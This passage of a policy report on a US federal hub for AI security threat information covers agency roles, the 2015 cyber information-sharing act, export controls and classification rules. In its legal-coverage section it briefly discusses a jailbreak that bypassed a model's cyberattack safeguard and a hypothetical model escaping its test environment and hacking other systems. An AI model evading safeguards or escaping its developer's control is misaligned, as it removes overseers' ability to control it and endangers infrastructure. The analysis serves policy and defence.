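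For a hub, the damage to CISA's relationships may matter more than the size of the cuts. In Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026), an industry source said that the cuts and the uncertainty about CISA's future had made it harder for companies to know whom to share threat intelligence with. The source added that the remaining staff did not seem free to work with industry or other agencies as they once had. A hub with contacts this uncertain would not receive some of the reports it was meant to combine.

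CAISI could lead instead if it became much larger. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a memo from the Federation of American Scientists, proposes turning it into "CAISI+". The center's director would be the president's principal adviser on AI risks, and could put warnings in the President's Daily Brief and call urgent meetings of National Security Council committees. The center would have 80 to 150 technical staff and a computing site cut off from outside networks, where they could test models without exposing them to theft. It would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run.

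This design would keep developers' reports with a civilian agency they already know. But it would be slow, since construction of the secure site would begin only 12 to 18 months into the plan. Even then, CAISI+ would have no intelligence sources of its own. ODNI and the NSA would have to agree to supply it, and a larger budget would not require them to share their most sensitive reports.

Matt Hayden, a former Homeland Security official, told Johnson that any attempt to name a federal lead for AI security would set off a turf war. By then, the administration's own directives had spread the work across many agencies.

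### What the June directives assigned

Section 3 of Executive Order 14409 requires the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to develop classified tests for deciding which AI models to label "covered frontier models". Before applying the label, the NSA's director must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, CISA's director and other defense officials. The same three agencies must design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether its model qualifies and give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The developer and the government can also choose those partners together. The order bars using this section to create a licensing requirement.

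The standards agency, NIST, which houses CAISI, has only a consulting role in designing the test and the framework. The order does not list NIST among the bodies that the NSA's director is to consult when deciding whether a model is covered. The order does not mention ODNI.

The order also leaves unclear who decides whether companies learn the test results. It directs the agencies to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", and the next sentence assigns "such a determination" to the NSA's director. In a letter to two White House officials, Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, reads this as giving the director control over sharing (Budd, 2026). But the phrase could refer only to the choice of covered models. This matters to developers because they cannot fix a weakness that the government finds but does not disclose to them.

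The Treasury's large role is recent. Horizon traces it to the day Anthropic announced Mythos, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called together the heads of the largest banks. He became one of the most active voices in AI policy, and the order gave his department the clearinghouse for software flaws and a share of the testing work.

On June 5, three days after the order, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which covers AI in defense and intelligence. According to Horizon, it makes the intelligence director responsible for setting priorities for collecting and analyzing intelligence on foreign AI. It also directs the NSA's AI Security Center to partner with willing companies to protect their technology. These partnerships could include joint test attacks on AI systems, help with vetting employees, shared research or tighter security at data centers. The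 memorandum does not mention the Commerce Department, so it gives CAISI no role in this work.

NSPM-11 also directs the FBI, ODNI and the Office of the National Cyber Director, among others, to build "deep, proactive" relationships with AI companies, according to Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026). The main purpose is to get new models to national security staff sooner. Hersman points out that the memorandum does not create a body for sharing classified threat information and leaves partnerships with companies ad hoc.

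After the two directives, at least six federal bodies had instructions to work with AI companies: the Treasury, the NSA, CISA, the FBI, ODNI and the National Cyber Director's office. None had the job of combining the companies' reports with what the intelligence agencies knew. A developer with eleven suspicious accounts to report could reasonably have called any of the six, or CAISI, and that agency would have had no clear instructions about whom to tell next.

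### The limits on CAISI

In March 2026, CAISI still expected to lead the government's evaluations of American and foreign models. A presentation by NIST (2026) listed agreements that gave CAISI privileged access to companies' models before and after release, and provided for sharing results confidentially so that the companies could improve their safeguards. It also listed coordinating other agencies' work on cyber, chemical and biological risks as one of CAISI's tasks.

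On June 9, a week after the June order, the Wall Street Journal published Amrith Ramkumar's *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Budd's June 26 letter cites the story as reporting that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings from tests of frontier models. He asked the administration to let the center keep working with other agencies and, as far as possible, publish its findings.

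Budd's best example is CAISI's work on DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. CAISI published security weaknesses in DeepSeek's models, which helped American businesses avoid unsafe products. The employee in the water case could read a published warning like this without a clearance or membership. Secrecy is easier to justify when a report describes exactly how to get dangerous help from a model, but officials could withhold those details and still publish the main finding.

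CAISI kept its testing work, and by October it had become the administration's main body for evaluating AI models, as Johnson reported in *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (2026). The order allows this, since it has the NSA designate covered models but does not stop CAISI from testing under its own voluntary agreements. Horizon also relays reports that the NSA's AI Security Center works with CAISI on evaluations. CAISI thus seems to do more in practice than the order assigns it, but an agreement between two offices is easier to end than a duty written into law.

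### The intelligence director as AI czar

On October 4, 2026, Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as White House AI czar and head of a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to NPR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). The task force would coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, infrastructure operators, consumers, public interest groups and religious organizations. Clayton had been a federal prosecutor in New York and chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, so he had more experience policing companies than running networks or testing AI models.

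Trump also named Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson, Office of Personnel Management director Scott Kupor, and Pentagon research chief Emil Michael. None of them runs an agency that defends civilian networks, and Geller pointed out CISA's absence the next day in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (2026).

The appointment makes ODNI the most likely home for a hub, because its director now has access to classified intelligence and a mandate to deal with AI companies. On November 12, the task force considered how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to a Reuters story relayed by EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026).

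But Clayton's two jobs may discourage developers from reporting candidly to ODNI. Gold (2026), in *The national intelligence chief steering AI*, reported that Clayton's task force was concentrating on using current law to make AI companies behave responsibly. Ferguson's commission enforces consumer protection and competition law. A developer thinking about sending ODNI an embarrassing report would know that its director also chairs a group looking for legal ways to discipline developers. Hersman's proposed firewall was meant to prevent this kind of overlap. If the White House wants candid reports to go to ODNI, it will have to set written rules for what the task force may see and how its members may use it.

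### Intelligence or civilian leadership

The case for having an intelligence agency lead the hub is based on access and skill. A civilian hub would always depend on intelligence agencies to decide what it could know, and the NSA has some of the government's strongest technical cyber talent. Clayton called superintelligence a "national security issue" in a CNBC interview in September. Even Budd, who wants CAISI to keep its role, calls the NSA's expertise critical and shares the administration's concern that foreign governments could steal models or tamper with their training data.

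OpenAI and others argued that a civilian agency should oversee model evaluations, according to Horizon, and OpenAI publicly pressed for CAISI to have a more central role. OpenAI has a stake in this, since it would benefit from a tester that cannot classify its results. But companies have some reason to trust CAISI. It already receives their models under voluntary agreements, and both Budd and the FAS memo describe it as credible with industry. The NSA would find it harder to win companies' trust, since it may want to keep some of the flaws they report for its own use.

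On October 13, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, wrote to Clayton and to Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser. They asked the administration to give CAISI the budget and expertise to keep up with frontier models, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*. Under their proposal, CAISI would lead the development of measurable safety standards. CAISI, the Energy Department and the department's laboratories would test models for serious national security risks, and qualified outside evaluators would add to the government's capacity.

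There was recent evidence for their concern about independence. Johnson reported that AI companies and auditors they choose do almost all current testing. Chris Painter, the president of METR, told Congress in September that OpenAI had invited his organization to investigate a hacking incident involving OpenAI's models, and that it had done so. METR could publish some findings, such as those about potentially catastrophic risks, but nondisclosure agreements restricted what it could say about the rest. A hub that relied on such investigations would get only what the developer had agreed to release.

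In a second letter to Clayton, dated November 17 and published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2026), Cantwell and Rounds were more specific about roles. NIST would set standards for AI tools that defend networks and for AI agents that search for flaws. CISA would speed up infrastructure operators' use of these tools, so that the tools reach hospitals, utilities and small businesses as well as large technology companies. The senators asked the task force to assign responsibilities to agencies, set milestones, and specify the money and legal powers required, but they did not ask for a change in its leadership.

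The disagreement over intelligence or civilian control is narrower than it sounds. OpenAI's reported objection is about who evaluates models. Budd wants the NSA and CAISI to work together and CAISI to publish, while Cantwell and Rounds want Clayton's task force to give civilian agencies more to do. All of these positions are compatible with ODNI combining the reports. Civilian agencies have a stronger claim to the work before and after that step. CAISI would receive companies' reports and test their models, and CISA would get the resulting warnings to the people who need them.

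### The British arrangement

Britain divides the work between two bodies. The AI Security Institute, part of the science and technology ministry, tests frontier models with the voluntary cooperation of developers and publishes much of its research. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warns organizations about cyberattacks and helps with serious incidents. The NCSC belongs to GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency and British counterpart of the NSA, so its staff can draw on secret intelligence when they write advice for the public.

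If the water case happened in Britain, the institute would be the natural place for the developer to discuss what its model could do. The NCSC could compare the eleven accounts with GCHQ's intercepts and write the warning to the utility. This route is shorter than the one from the NSA through ODNI to CISA, because the organization that holds the secret also has the job of warning the public. The drawback is that the defenders work for an agency that also uses software flaws to spy, the same conflict that makes some companies wary of the NSA. The two British bodies must also keep each other informed, since the institute knows more about the models and the NCSC knows more about the attackers.

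The NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which houses the agency's AI Security Center, is the nearest American equivalent to the NCSC. It works with defense contractors, other companies and federal agencies, according to Horizon. But CISA has the main responsibility for civilian infrastructure, so copying the British design would mean moving much of CISA's work into the NSA or giving CISA far better access to intelligence.

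Britain also put more money into the civilian half from the start. The institute's initial funding was £100 million, according to the FAS memo. Rosen and Covino suggest that CAISI stretch its resources by working with the institute to share information, evaluate models and exchange staff. Hersman thinks a fully joint center would take too long to negotiate and suggests starting with a looser network of national bodies.

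### Comparing the candidates

No candidate agency in the United States has everything a hub needs. ODNI has the classified intelligence, but it depends on other agencies for technical work and has little experience working with AI developers. CAISI has that experience and much of the technical knowledge, but it has no statute of its own and too few people. CISA has the clearest legal duty to infrastructure operators, and it is far larger than CAISI even after losing staff.

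On the present evidence, the Rosen and Covino plan is the best starting point. It requires the fewest new structures, and the czar appointment has already given ODNI a more central role. But the plan will work only if Congress funds CAISI and the White House adds CISA to the task force. Until then, ODNI would do better to send its unclassified warnings through WaterISAC and its counterparts as well as CISA. The ratings below are rough judgments of each candidate as it stood in late 2026.

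| Candidate lead | Legal authority | Access to secrets | Technical skill | Industry trust | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODNI | Medium: coordinates intelligence, but has no role in the June order | High | Low: relies on other agencies | Medium: little history with developers, and its director also leads the task force | Medium: can borrow from other agencies |
| NSA | Medium: designates covered models, but infrastructure is mainly CISA's job | High | High on cyberattacks | Medium: may want to keep flaws secret | High |
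| CISA | High: legal duty to help infrastructure operators | Medium | Medium: has lost many AI security experts | Medium: companies are unsure whom to contact | Medium: has lost about a third |
| CAISI | Low: no statute of its own, and only a consulting role for its parent | Low: depends on the NSA and others | High on AI models | High: voluntary agreements with developers | Low: $10 million a year |
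| New fusion center | None until the government creates it | High, if ODNI or a similar agency houses it | Unknown: would depend on borrowed experts | Unknown: companies would help govern it | None yet |
| AI-ISAC | None yet: the last known step was a draft memo | Low: would depend on what agencies release | Medium: would depend on its members | Medium: familiar form, but no members yet | None yet |
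| Existing ISACs | Low: voluntary membership bodies | Medium: have channels for sensitive warnings | Medium: know their own industries better than AI models | High among members | Medium: varies by industry |

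## Protecting companies that report

Whichever agency runs the hub, the developer's lawyers will want to read the report on the eleven accounts before it goes out. One of the accounts may belong to the consultancy that works for the pump manufacturer, and the consultancy could sue if it learns that the developer gave its prompts to the government. Federal privacy law also restricts what some online services may voluntarily tell officials about customers' messages. If the developer sends its list to rivals and they all close the accounts, the customers could accuse the companies of an illegal boycott under antitrust law.

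A regulator could also treat the report as evidence of poor safeguards. The model's answers could reveal trade secrets, and if they touch on weapons, sending them to the wrong person could breach export controls. Once a federal agency holds the report, anyone can request it under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). FOIA exempts trade secrets and some commercial information, but the agency's FOIA office makes the final decision, as CISA (2024) explained in its guidance for infrastructure companies. Some state open-records laws don't explicitly protect information about infrastructure.

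CNAS's *America's AI Cyber Defense Gap Needs Congress to Act* (2026) argues that legal fears have kept warnings from the government before. In May 2000, an information-sharing group for financial firms learned of the ILOVEYOU virus hours before the government did, but did not alert agencies directly. The virus spread to an estimated 10 percent of all internet-connected devices. The paper offers no evidence that legal fears were the reason the group did not alert the agencies.

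### What the 2015 sharing act protects

Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 to remove most of these risks for "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures". Companies may share both with each other and with the government for a cybersecurity purpose, even if another law would otherwise forbid it. They have no duty to share anything or to act on what they receive.

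An indicator is information needed to describe or identify any of the following:

- malicious reconnaissance, including unusual communications that appear meant to gather technical information about a threat or vulnerability
- a security vulnerability, or unusual activity that suggests one
- a way of defeating a security control or exploiting a vulnerability
- a way of tricking a legitimate user into helping with either
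- malicious command and control, meaning an attacker's remote direction of hacked machines
- the actual or potential harm from an incident, including a description of stolen data
- any other attribute of a cybersecurity threat, unless another law forbids its disclosure

A "cybersecurity threat" is an action on or through an information system that may lead to an unauthorized effort to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of a system or its data. The definition excludes actions that the First Amendment protects and actions that only break a consumer service's terms of use. The second exclusion matters to AI developers because much chatbot misuse is first identified as a breach of the chatbot's usage rules.

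A defensive measure is a technique, device, signature or procedure that detects, prevents or reduces a known or suspected threat or vulnerability. A filter that recognized the hacking group's prompts would probably qualify. The definition excludes measures that break into or substantially harm someone else's system, so it does not cover hacking back.

Before sharing an indicator, a company must remove any personal information that it knows has no direct connection to a threat. It can do this by hand or with software. The rule covers only what the company knows when it shares the indicator, so the developer in the water case would not have to find out whether one of the account holders was a student. Federal agencies must do a similar check before they pass an indicator on.

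Courts must promptly dismiss a lawsuit against a company for sharing or receiving an indicator in the way the act prescribes. This protects only the sharing, so the utility could still sue the developer if the developer's own negligence helped the attackers.

The antitrust protection lets companies exchange indicators and defensive measures and help each other deal with a threat. It does not permit boycotts or the exchange of customer lists or future competitive plans. The developer could therefore send its rivals the eleven accounts' internet addresses, but agreeing with them to refuse service to the account holders would be much riskier.

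Government agencies must withhold shared indicators from FOIA requesters, and a company does not give up trade-secret protection by sharing. Officials may use the information for cybersecurity and to respond to a specific threat of death, serious injury or serious economic harm, including threats from terrorism or weapons of mass destruction. They may also use it to protect children from serious threats and to investigate certain crimes, such as identity theft, espionage and the theft of trade secrets. They may not use it to regulate a company's lawful activities, including through enforcement action, although they may draw on it when writing cybersecurity rules.

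The protection from lawsuits depends on where a report goes. As CNAS notes, it applies to information that companies send through designated Homeland Security channels. The narrow exceptions mainly cover follow-up messages and a company's contacts with its own regulator. A developer that sent an indicator directly to the NSA or CAISI would keep the FOIA protection and the limits on regulatory use, but a customer could still sue it for sharing.

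This is a problem for Rosen and Covino's plan, in which developers report to CAISI. The simplest fix is for developers to report to CISA, which would immediately send a copy to CAISI. The act also lets the president open a second protected channel at another agency, such as ODNI or the Commerce Department, after certifying the need to Congress. That agency cannot be the Defense Department, which includes the NSA.

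### A law that keeps expiring

These protections have depended on temporary extensions for more than a year. The act first expired at the end of September 2025, and companies went without it for over six weeks until Congress restored it through January 30, 2026. It lapsed again for a few days before Congress extended it on February 3 to September. *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the next stopgap extended it to December 11.

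The act is therefore still in force, but close to expiring. *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (Matishak, 2026) reports that House members introduced a spending bill on December 8 that would fund the government through March 19 and extend the act again.

The main obstacle has been Rand Paul, the Republican chairman of the Senate Homeland Security Committee. He wants any long renewal to include an amendment that would stop officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, has sponsored two bills to renew the act through fiscal 2035 and accuses Paul of confusing it with the agency CISA, according to *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (Roll Call, 2026). The Trump administration also wants a renewal of several years. In November, a coalition of 35 industry groups asked Congress to act,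 according to *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections* (DiMolfetta, 2026). They wanted a ten-year renewal in the annual defense policy bill, according to *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026).

The prospects should improve in 2027, when Democrats take over the Senate. Matishak expects the committee to be led by Maggie Hassan, who co-sponsored one of Peters's bills.

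It is hard to tell how much harm the lapses have done. CNAS quotes a congressional staffer's guess that letting the act expire would cut the flow of threat information by 80 to 90 percent. Michael Daniel co-wrote the CNAS article and runs the Cyber Threat Alliance, whose member companies exchange threat intelligence. He later told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" without a long-term renewal. But the alliance's members already had contracts and were used to sharing. Daniel thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organizations that were new to sharing or wanted to share more. AI developers are among the newcomers a hub needs most.

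Information that companies shared before the act expires keeps its protection afterwards. A company that shares during a gap depends on Congress to protect it retroactively, as one of Peters's bills proposed to do for the 2025 lapse. A hub could reduce this problem by signing agreements with developers that limit how it uses their reports even if the act lapses, but these agreements could not stop a third party from suing.

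### Four reports under the definition

Congress wrote the definition of an indicator with attacks on computers in mind. Homeland Security updated its guidance on the act in November 2025, but according to CNAS the guidance still does not mention AI. The classifications below are therefore interpretations of the act, and a court might disagree with some.

| Report | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
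| Internet address that an attacker uses to control hacked machines | Yes | It identifies malicious command and control |
| Jailbreak prompt | Unclear | It may defeat a security control, depending on what the safeguard protects |
| Finding that a model helps with pathogen design | No | The danger is to people, and nobody is attacking an information system |
| Model that left its test environment | Partly | The weakness it used is a vulnerability, but the rest of the report may fall outside |

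The eleven accounts probably fall within the definition too. Their owners appear to be gathering technical information about a vulnerability. The developer cannot prove what the owners intend, but the act covers communications even if they only appear to have that purpose.

Some jailbreaks may not defeat a "security control", which in the act means a control that protects an information system or its information. A prompt that makes a company's AI assistant reveal customers' records does defeat such a control. A prompt that gets a chatbot to explain how to make a nerve agent does not obviously do so, because that safeguard protects the public and the computer keeps working normally.

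The Fable 5 jailbreak falls in between. It bypassed a safeguard meant to stop the model from helping people attack other systems, so Amazon could have argued that the prompt was an attribute of a cybersecurity threat. The software flaws the model identified are easier to classify because they count as vulnerabilities no matter how Amazon's researchers obtained them.

The pathogen finding may be the most dangerous of the four, but it has the weakest protection. Officials are allowed to use an indicator to prevent an attack with a weapon of mass destruction, but a warning about such a weapon is not an indicator just because a computer produced it. The developer would have to rely on ordinary trade-secret law, FOIA's exemptions and whatever the hub promised by contract.

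If a model leaves its test environment, a company's report could describe the misconfigured server or software flaw that let it out, and the act would cover that description. If the model then broke into another company's computers, the act would also cover a description of its methods, since the definition does not require the attacker to be human. But the act may not cover test scores and training details that help explain why the model acted this way, because they may not be necessary to describe a cybersecurity threat. Other developers would probably find those details the most useful part of the report.

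Daniel believes that the existing definitions could cover much of what AI companies need to share, but would add distillation attacks, in which someone queries a model at scale and trains a competing model on its answers. CNAS would explicitly protect reports of the unusual query patterns that reveal such attacks. Neither change would help with pathogens. A more useful amendment for a hub would cover evidence that an AI model can seriously help with a mass-casualty weapon or has escaped its developer's control, and would protect that evidence only when a company sends it to a named government recipient. A broad exemption for all "AI safety information" could let companies label almost any embarrassing document as protected.

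### ANCHOR-CI and its predecessor

The Federal Advisory Committee Act also affects what companies can discuss with officials as a group. It normally requires open meetings with public notice when the government asks a group of outsiders for collective advice. The Department of Homeland Security (2006) exempted the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC) from the act because open discussion could show enemies how to attack infrastructure. The department abolished the council in March 2025. Some industries then stopped discussing certain sensitive matters with the government, according to industry representatives quoted by Smart Cities Dive.

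On July 1, 2026, Homeland Security published a Federal Register notice setting up a replacement, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI). CISA manages its councils, which can represent a sector, several sectors, an industry or a region. Intelligence and law enforcement officials may use the councils to review threats and possible vulnerabilities with companies, according to the notice as quoted in CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity*. The notice exempts ANCHOR-CI from the Federal Advisory Committee Act. The arrangement lasts two years, and the department can renew it.

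Trade groups complain that ANCHOR-CI lacks its predecessor's liability protection. The HIPAA Journal says that protection let executives discuss incidents without antitrust or regulatory exposure. Errol Weiss, chief security officer of the health sector's ISAC, told Smart Cities Dive that industry leaders had counted on it. Jennifer Lyn Walker of WaterISAC was also concerned about its absence.

But the Department of Homeland Security's *Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council Charter* (2022) contains no liability or antitrust clause. It closes most meetings to the public, leaves the council's records subject to FOIA, and directs participants to mark information that other laws protect, including cyber threat indicators. The department may have added a clause when it renewed the charter in 2024. If it didn't, the protection that companies remember probably came from closed meetings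 and from other laws, including the 2015 sharing act. In that case, ANCHOR-CI would have lost less protection than its critics think, and letting the sharing act lapse would do more harm than leaving a liability or antitrust clause out of the new councils' rules.

The developer would not need a council to report the eleven accounts. CISA said that meetings held only to give information or briefings did not count as advisory under CIPAC. A council would be more useful if developers and officials wanted to agree on a common scale for jailbreaks or recommend reporting rules. AI is not one of the 16 infrastructure sectors, but it could fit one of ANCHOR-CI's industry councils.

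### Antitrust and export controls

In April 2014, a year before the sharing act, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued a joint policy statement on antitrust and cybersecurity information. They reasoned that a properly designed exchange of technical details, such as the signature of a malicious file, was unlikely to harm competition because such details are very different from prices, output or business plans. The statement described how the two agencies would approach a case, but it could not stop a competitor from suing. The 2015 exemption is stronger because it changed the law.

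Hersman treats the 2014 statement as a precedent for sharing other kinds of AI threat information. The precedent should apply to a description of a suspicious user or a new jailbreak. It is less convincing for capability findings, because rivals can learn what a developer is about to sell from a detailed score of its unreleased model. The Frontier Model Forum has built legal and technical safeguards into its exchange partly for antitrust reasons. Hersman suggests combining anonymized data inside the hub instead of passing it between companies. But there are only a handful of frontier developers, so rivals may still guess where a finding came from.

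Export controls are a harder problem. Under US rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country generally counts as an export to that person's country. Suppose a developer's tester gets a model to describe an unpublished way of making a dangerous virus easier to spread. The answer may be controlled technology. The company could break the law by sending it to other developers, whose security teams include foreign nationals, or to Britain's AI Security Institute. It may already have broken the law if the tester or a colleague who read the answer was a foreign national, and reporting the finding would then reveal the breach.

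Hersman writes that passing on controlled findings can expose a laboratory to civil penalties and criminal liability, so staying silent is safer. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act does not cover these findings, because a pathogen finding is not a cyber threat indicator. She thinks a formal hub could at least settle who may receive such information and how, but a full solution may require legislation.

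Congress could create a narrow safe harbor for a company that promptly sends a controlled finding to the hub and nobody else. The safe harbor should also cover the company's accidental release of the finding to its own testers, which the report would reveal. Otherwise, companies will still have a reason to keep quiet. Until Congress acts, a developer could first tell the hub only that a model had crossed the developer's threshold for help with pathogen design. The hub could then arrange for a cleared official to read the details.

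### A firewall between the hub and regulators

Without the firewall that Hersman proposes, a company that expects its security team's suspicions to appear in an enforcement case will report fewer of them or have lawyers rewrite them until they are useless.

The argument against shielding reports from regulators is that they cannot enforce the law without facts that companies would prefer to hide. If a developer advertises its model as safe while telling the hub about repeated failures, customers would benefit from someone finding out. A complete firewall between the hub and regulators would keep the hub's evidence of deception from the agencies responsible for punishing it.

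The FTC's current investigation shows how much a firewall would matter. In mid-October 2026, the commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

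The FTC did this without a hub. Even with a firewall around the hub, it could still demand a company's original logs, emails and test results. But it would lose tips about which company to investigate and which documents to request. That loss matters when an incident is secret, though mandatory incident reports can supply part of the missing information if the law lets regulators use them.

A broad subpoena for documents about safety incidents could also cover a developer's own copy of its report to the hub. Keeping the hub's files from the FTC would achieve little if the commission could get the same report from the developer. The sharing act restricts how officials use indicators that companies give the government, but it does not clearly cover copies that a regulator obtains from the companies themselves.

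CIRCIA, the 2022 law on incident reports from infrastructure operators, has a better rule. It keeps a report, and any document created solely to prepare it, out of evidence in court and regulatory proceedings, but leaves ordinary business records available. A hub's founding law should make the same distinction. The FTC could then obtain the server logs showing what a model did, but not a message written solely for the report in which an engineer guessed why.

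The protection also needs exceptions. American pilots can report safety problems to a system run by NASA, and the aviation regulator does not use those reports in enforcement unless they concern accidents or crimes. An AI hub could likewise withhold protection from reports that concern crimes or are deliberately false. It should also be able to alert any agency that can stop an immediate danger. That agency could restrict a model while the danger lasted, but could not use the report to fine the company that sent it. The hub would record each alert and tell the company about it as soon as it safely could.

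FTC chairman Ferguson sits on Clayton's AI task force, so the rules for a hub at ODNI should at least keep company reports out of the task force's papers unless one of the exceptions applies.

Companies named in someone else's report need a separate safeguard. In June, the government ordered Anthropic to withdraw its models after a report from Amazon, and a firewall that protects only the sender would not have helped. Before acting on such a report, the hub should show the company as much of the evidence as secrecy allows and give it a chance to reply, even if an emergency leaves only a few hours.

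## Handling classified information and guarding the store

Officials can more easily show a company the evidence against it when that evidence is a report from Amazon than when it is an intercepted message. In the water case, the hub would need the intelligence agency's permission before telling the developer that a foreign government's hackers were behind some of the eleven accounts. It would also have to protect the developer's report, because the hackers could learn from it which accounts and flaws the defenders had noticed.

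### Who may see a secret

President Obama set the rules for classifying information in *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which the Information Security Oversight Office at the National Archives oversees. The order has three levels of classification, based on the harm a leak could reasonably be expected to do to national security. A leak of Confidential information could cause damage, Secret information serious damage, and Top Secret information "exceptionally grave damage". The official who classifies something must be able to identify or describe that damage. Officials must not classify information if there is significant doubt about whether it needs to be classified.

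To read a classified document, a person needs a clearance at its level, a signed nondisclosure agreement, and a "need to know", meaning that their work requires the information. Agencies put the most sensitive material in compartments, which are open only to people on an approved list. The order lets a few senior officials create these "special access programs", and only when the information faces an exceptional threat and the normal rules would not protect it. An ODNI analyst with a Top Secret clearance may therefore be unable to open the NSA's report on the hacking group until someone adds the analyst to the list.

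By default, an agency that receives a classified report may pass it to another agency if the new readers meet the conditions for access. But the agency that wrote the report can mark it so that nobody may forward it without its permission. With that marking, ODNI could not send an NSA report to cleared staff at CISA until the NSA agreed.

ODNI's *ICD 710*, a directive on classification markings, instructs originators to decide on dissemination controls separately from classification and to use the least restrictive ones that apply. A cautious officer may still choose tighter controls, because a leak is more likely to get the officer into trouble than a warning that never went out. A hub would do better to agree on response times with each agency in advance, such as two hours for a report about a threat to infrastructure.

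### How company data becomes secret

The developer's list of accounts starts out unclassified and would normally stay that way in the developer's own files, because the order covers only information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that someone produces for it. But if the hub writes a report noting that four of the eleven internet addresses also appear in the intercepted messages, that report is secret because it reveals the interception. The hub must carry over the markings from the report's secret sources, including the longest period of secrecy that applies to any of them.

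A hub can also create classified information by combining unclassified reports. Under the order, officials may classify a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals an association that the separate items do not, and that association meets the usual tests for classification. For example, three developers might each report which industrial programs their suspicious users ask about, while the manufacturers' websites name the utilities that run those programs. Together, these facts could show which towns' water supplies an attacker could most easily cut off. The order lists infrastructure vulnerabilities among the subjects that officials may classify.

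A breach in November 2026 showed why a collection can be more sensitive than its parts. *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI* (Starks, 2026) reports that hackers got into a system the CIA and ODNI used to analyze public and commercial information. A source told Starks that the intruders did not reach classified networks. But Ben Bernstein of the security firm Huntress pointed out that an adversary who can see what analysts are searching for learns about US intelligence priorities and blind spots. An intruder would learn just as much from a hub's search history.

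The main drawback for companies is that they may not learn what the hub finds in their reports. The developer could keep using its own list, but the hub might be unable to say which four accounts mattered. The order offers a partial remedy, which is that secrets making up only a small part of a document should go in a classified addendum whenever practicable. The hub could keep the developer's report as a separate unclassified record and put the secret comparison in an addendum. CISA could then use the developer's facts without waiting for the NSA.

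A government contractor, licensee or grantee that produces something it believes should be classified must protect the information and promptly send it to an agency with the right expertise, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. Several AI developers have government contracts, so a worrying test result could fall under this rule, and 30 days is a long wait for a company about to release a model.

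Congress set stricter rules for nuclear information in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The act restricts data about the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, the production of plutonium and enriched uranium, and the use of those materials to generate energy, unless the government has released the data. The restriction applies even if no official has classified the data, on the reasoning that a workable bomb design is dangerous no matter who wrote it. Lawyers call such data "born secret".

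An AI model could therefore produce restricted data by working out a weapon detail from public physics, even if nobody in government had seen the answer. The courts have never settled whether the act can bind private people who work out such details themselves. In 1979, the government won a temporary order stopping the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case after others published similar material. A developer would be wise not to paste such an answer into a hub's ordinary web form. The developer could instead report only that the model had produced something worrying and let the National Nuclear Security Administration, which already tests Anthropic's models, collect the rest.

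### Getting secrets to people outside government

Classified information, or something useful based on it, can reach a company or utility in several ways. The speeds below are rough estimates.

| Route | Who receives it | Speed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared company staff | A few US citizens at each company | Months to clear someone, then hours | Background checks, secure rooms, and staff who cannot tell their colleagues what they know |
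| One-time read-in | One person, on one subject | Days, or hours with preparation | Officials' time, and no follow-up |
| Emergency disclosure | Anyone who must act | Hours or less | Risk to the source; allowed only in narrow circumstances |
| Tear line | People with a lower clearance, or everyone | Same day, if the author writes it with the report | Readers lose the evidence behind the warning |
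| Timed downgrading | More people, later | Days to decades | The information may be out of date |
| Unclassified work with the NSA | Partner companies | Continuous, once a partnership exists | Companies must take some advice on trust |

Cleared staff can discuss a threat in the most detail, but they may struggle to act on it. The developer's cleared security chief could learn which government employs the hackers, but could not tell the engineers who search the company's logs. The chief could ask them to look harder at the eleven accounts without saying why, but they would probably guess the reason. Hersman expects a hub to rely on a small core of cleared experts and to give other people one-time briefings when a case requires it.

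In a one-time briefing, or "read-in", officials tell a person about one subject without giving them continuing access to secrets. Avril Haines, the director of national intelligence under President Biden, planned to make read-ins more common. In 2024, her office was writing a policy on them and on a partly public library of intelligence products cleared for companies and academics, according to Federal News Network. Defense One's *US intelligence agencies seek closer partnerships with private sector* (2024) reported that the office was also training specialists to downgrade classified information for companies. Intelligence officers' future performance reviews were to include a goal for working with industry. It is unclear how much of this survived the change of administration and the office's large staff cuts in 2025.

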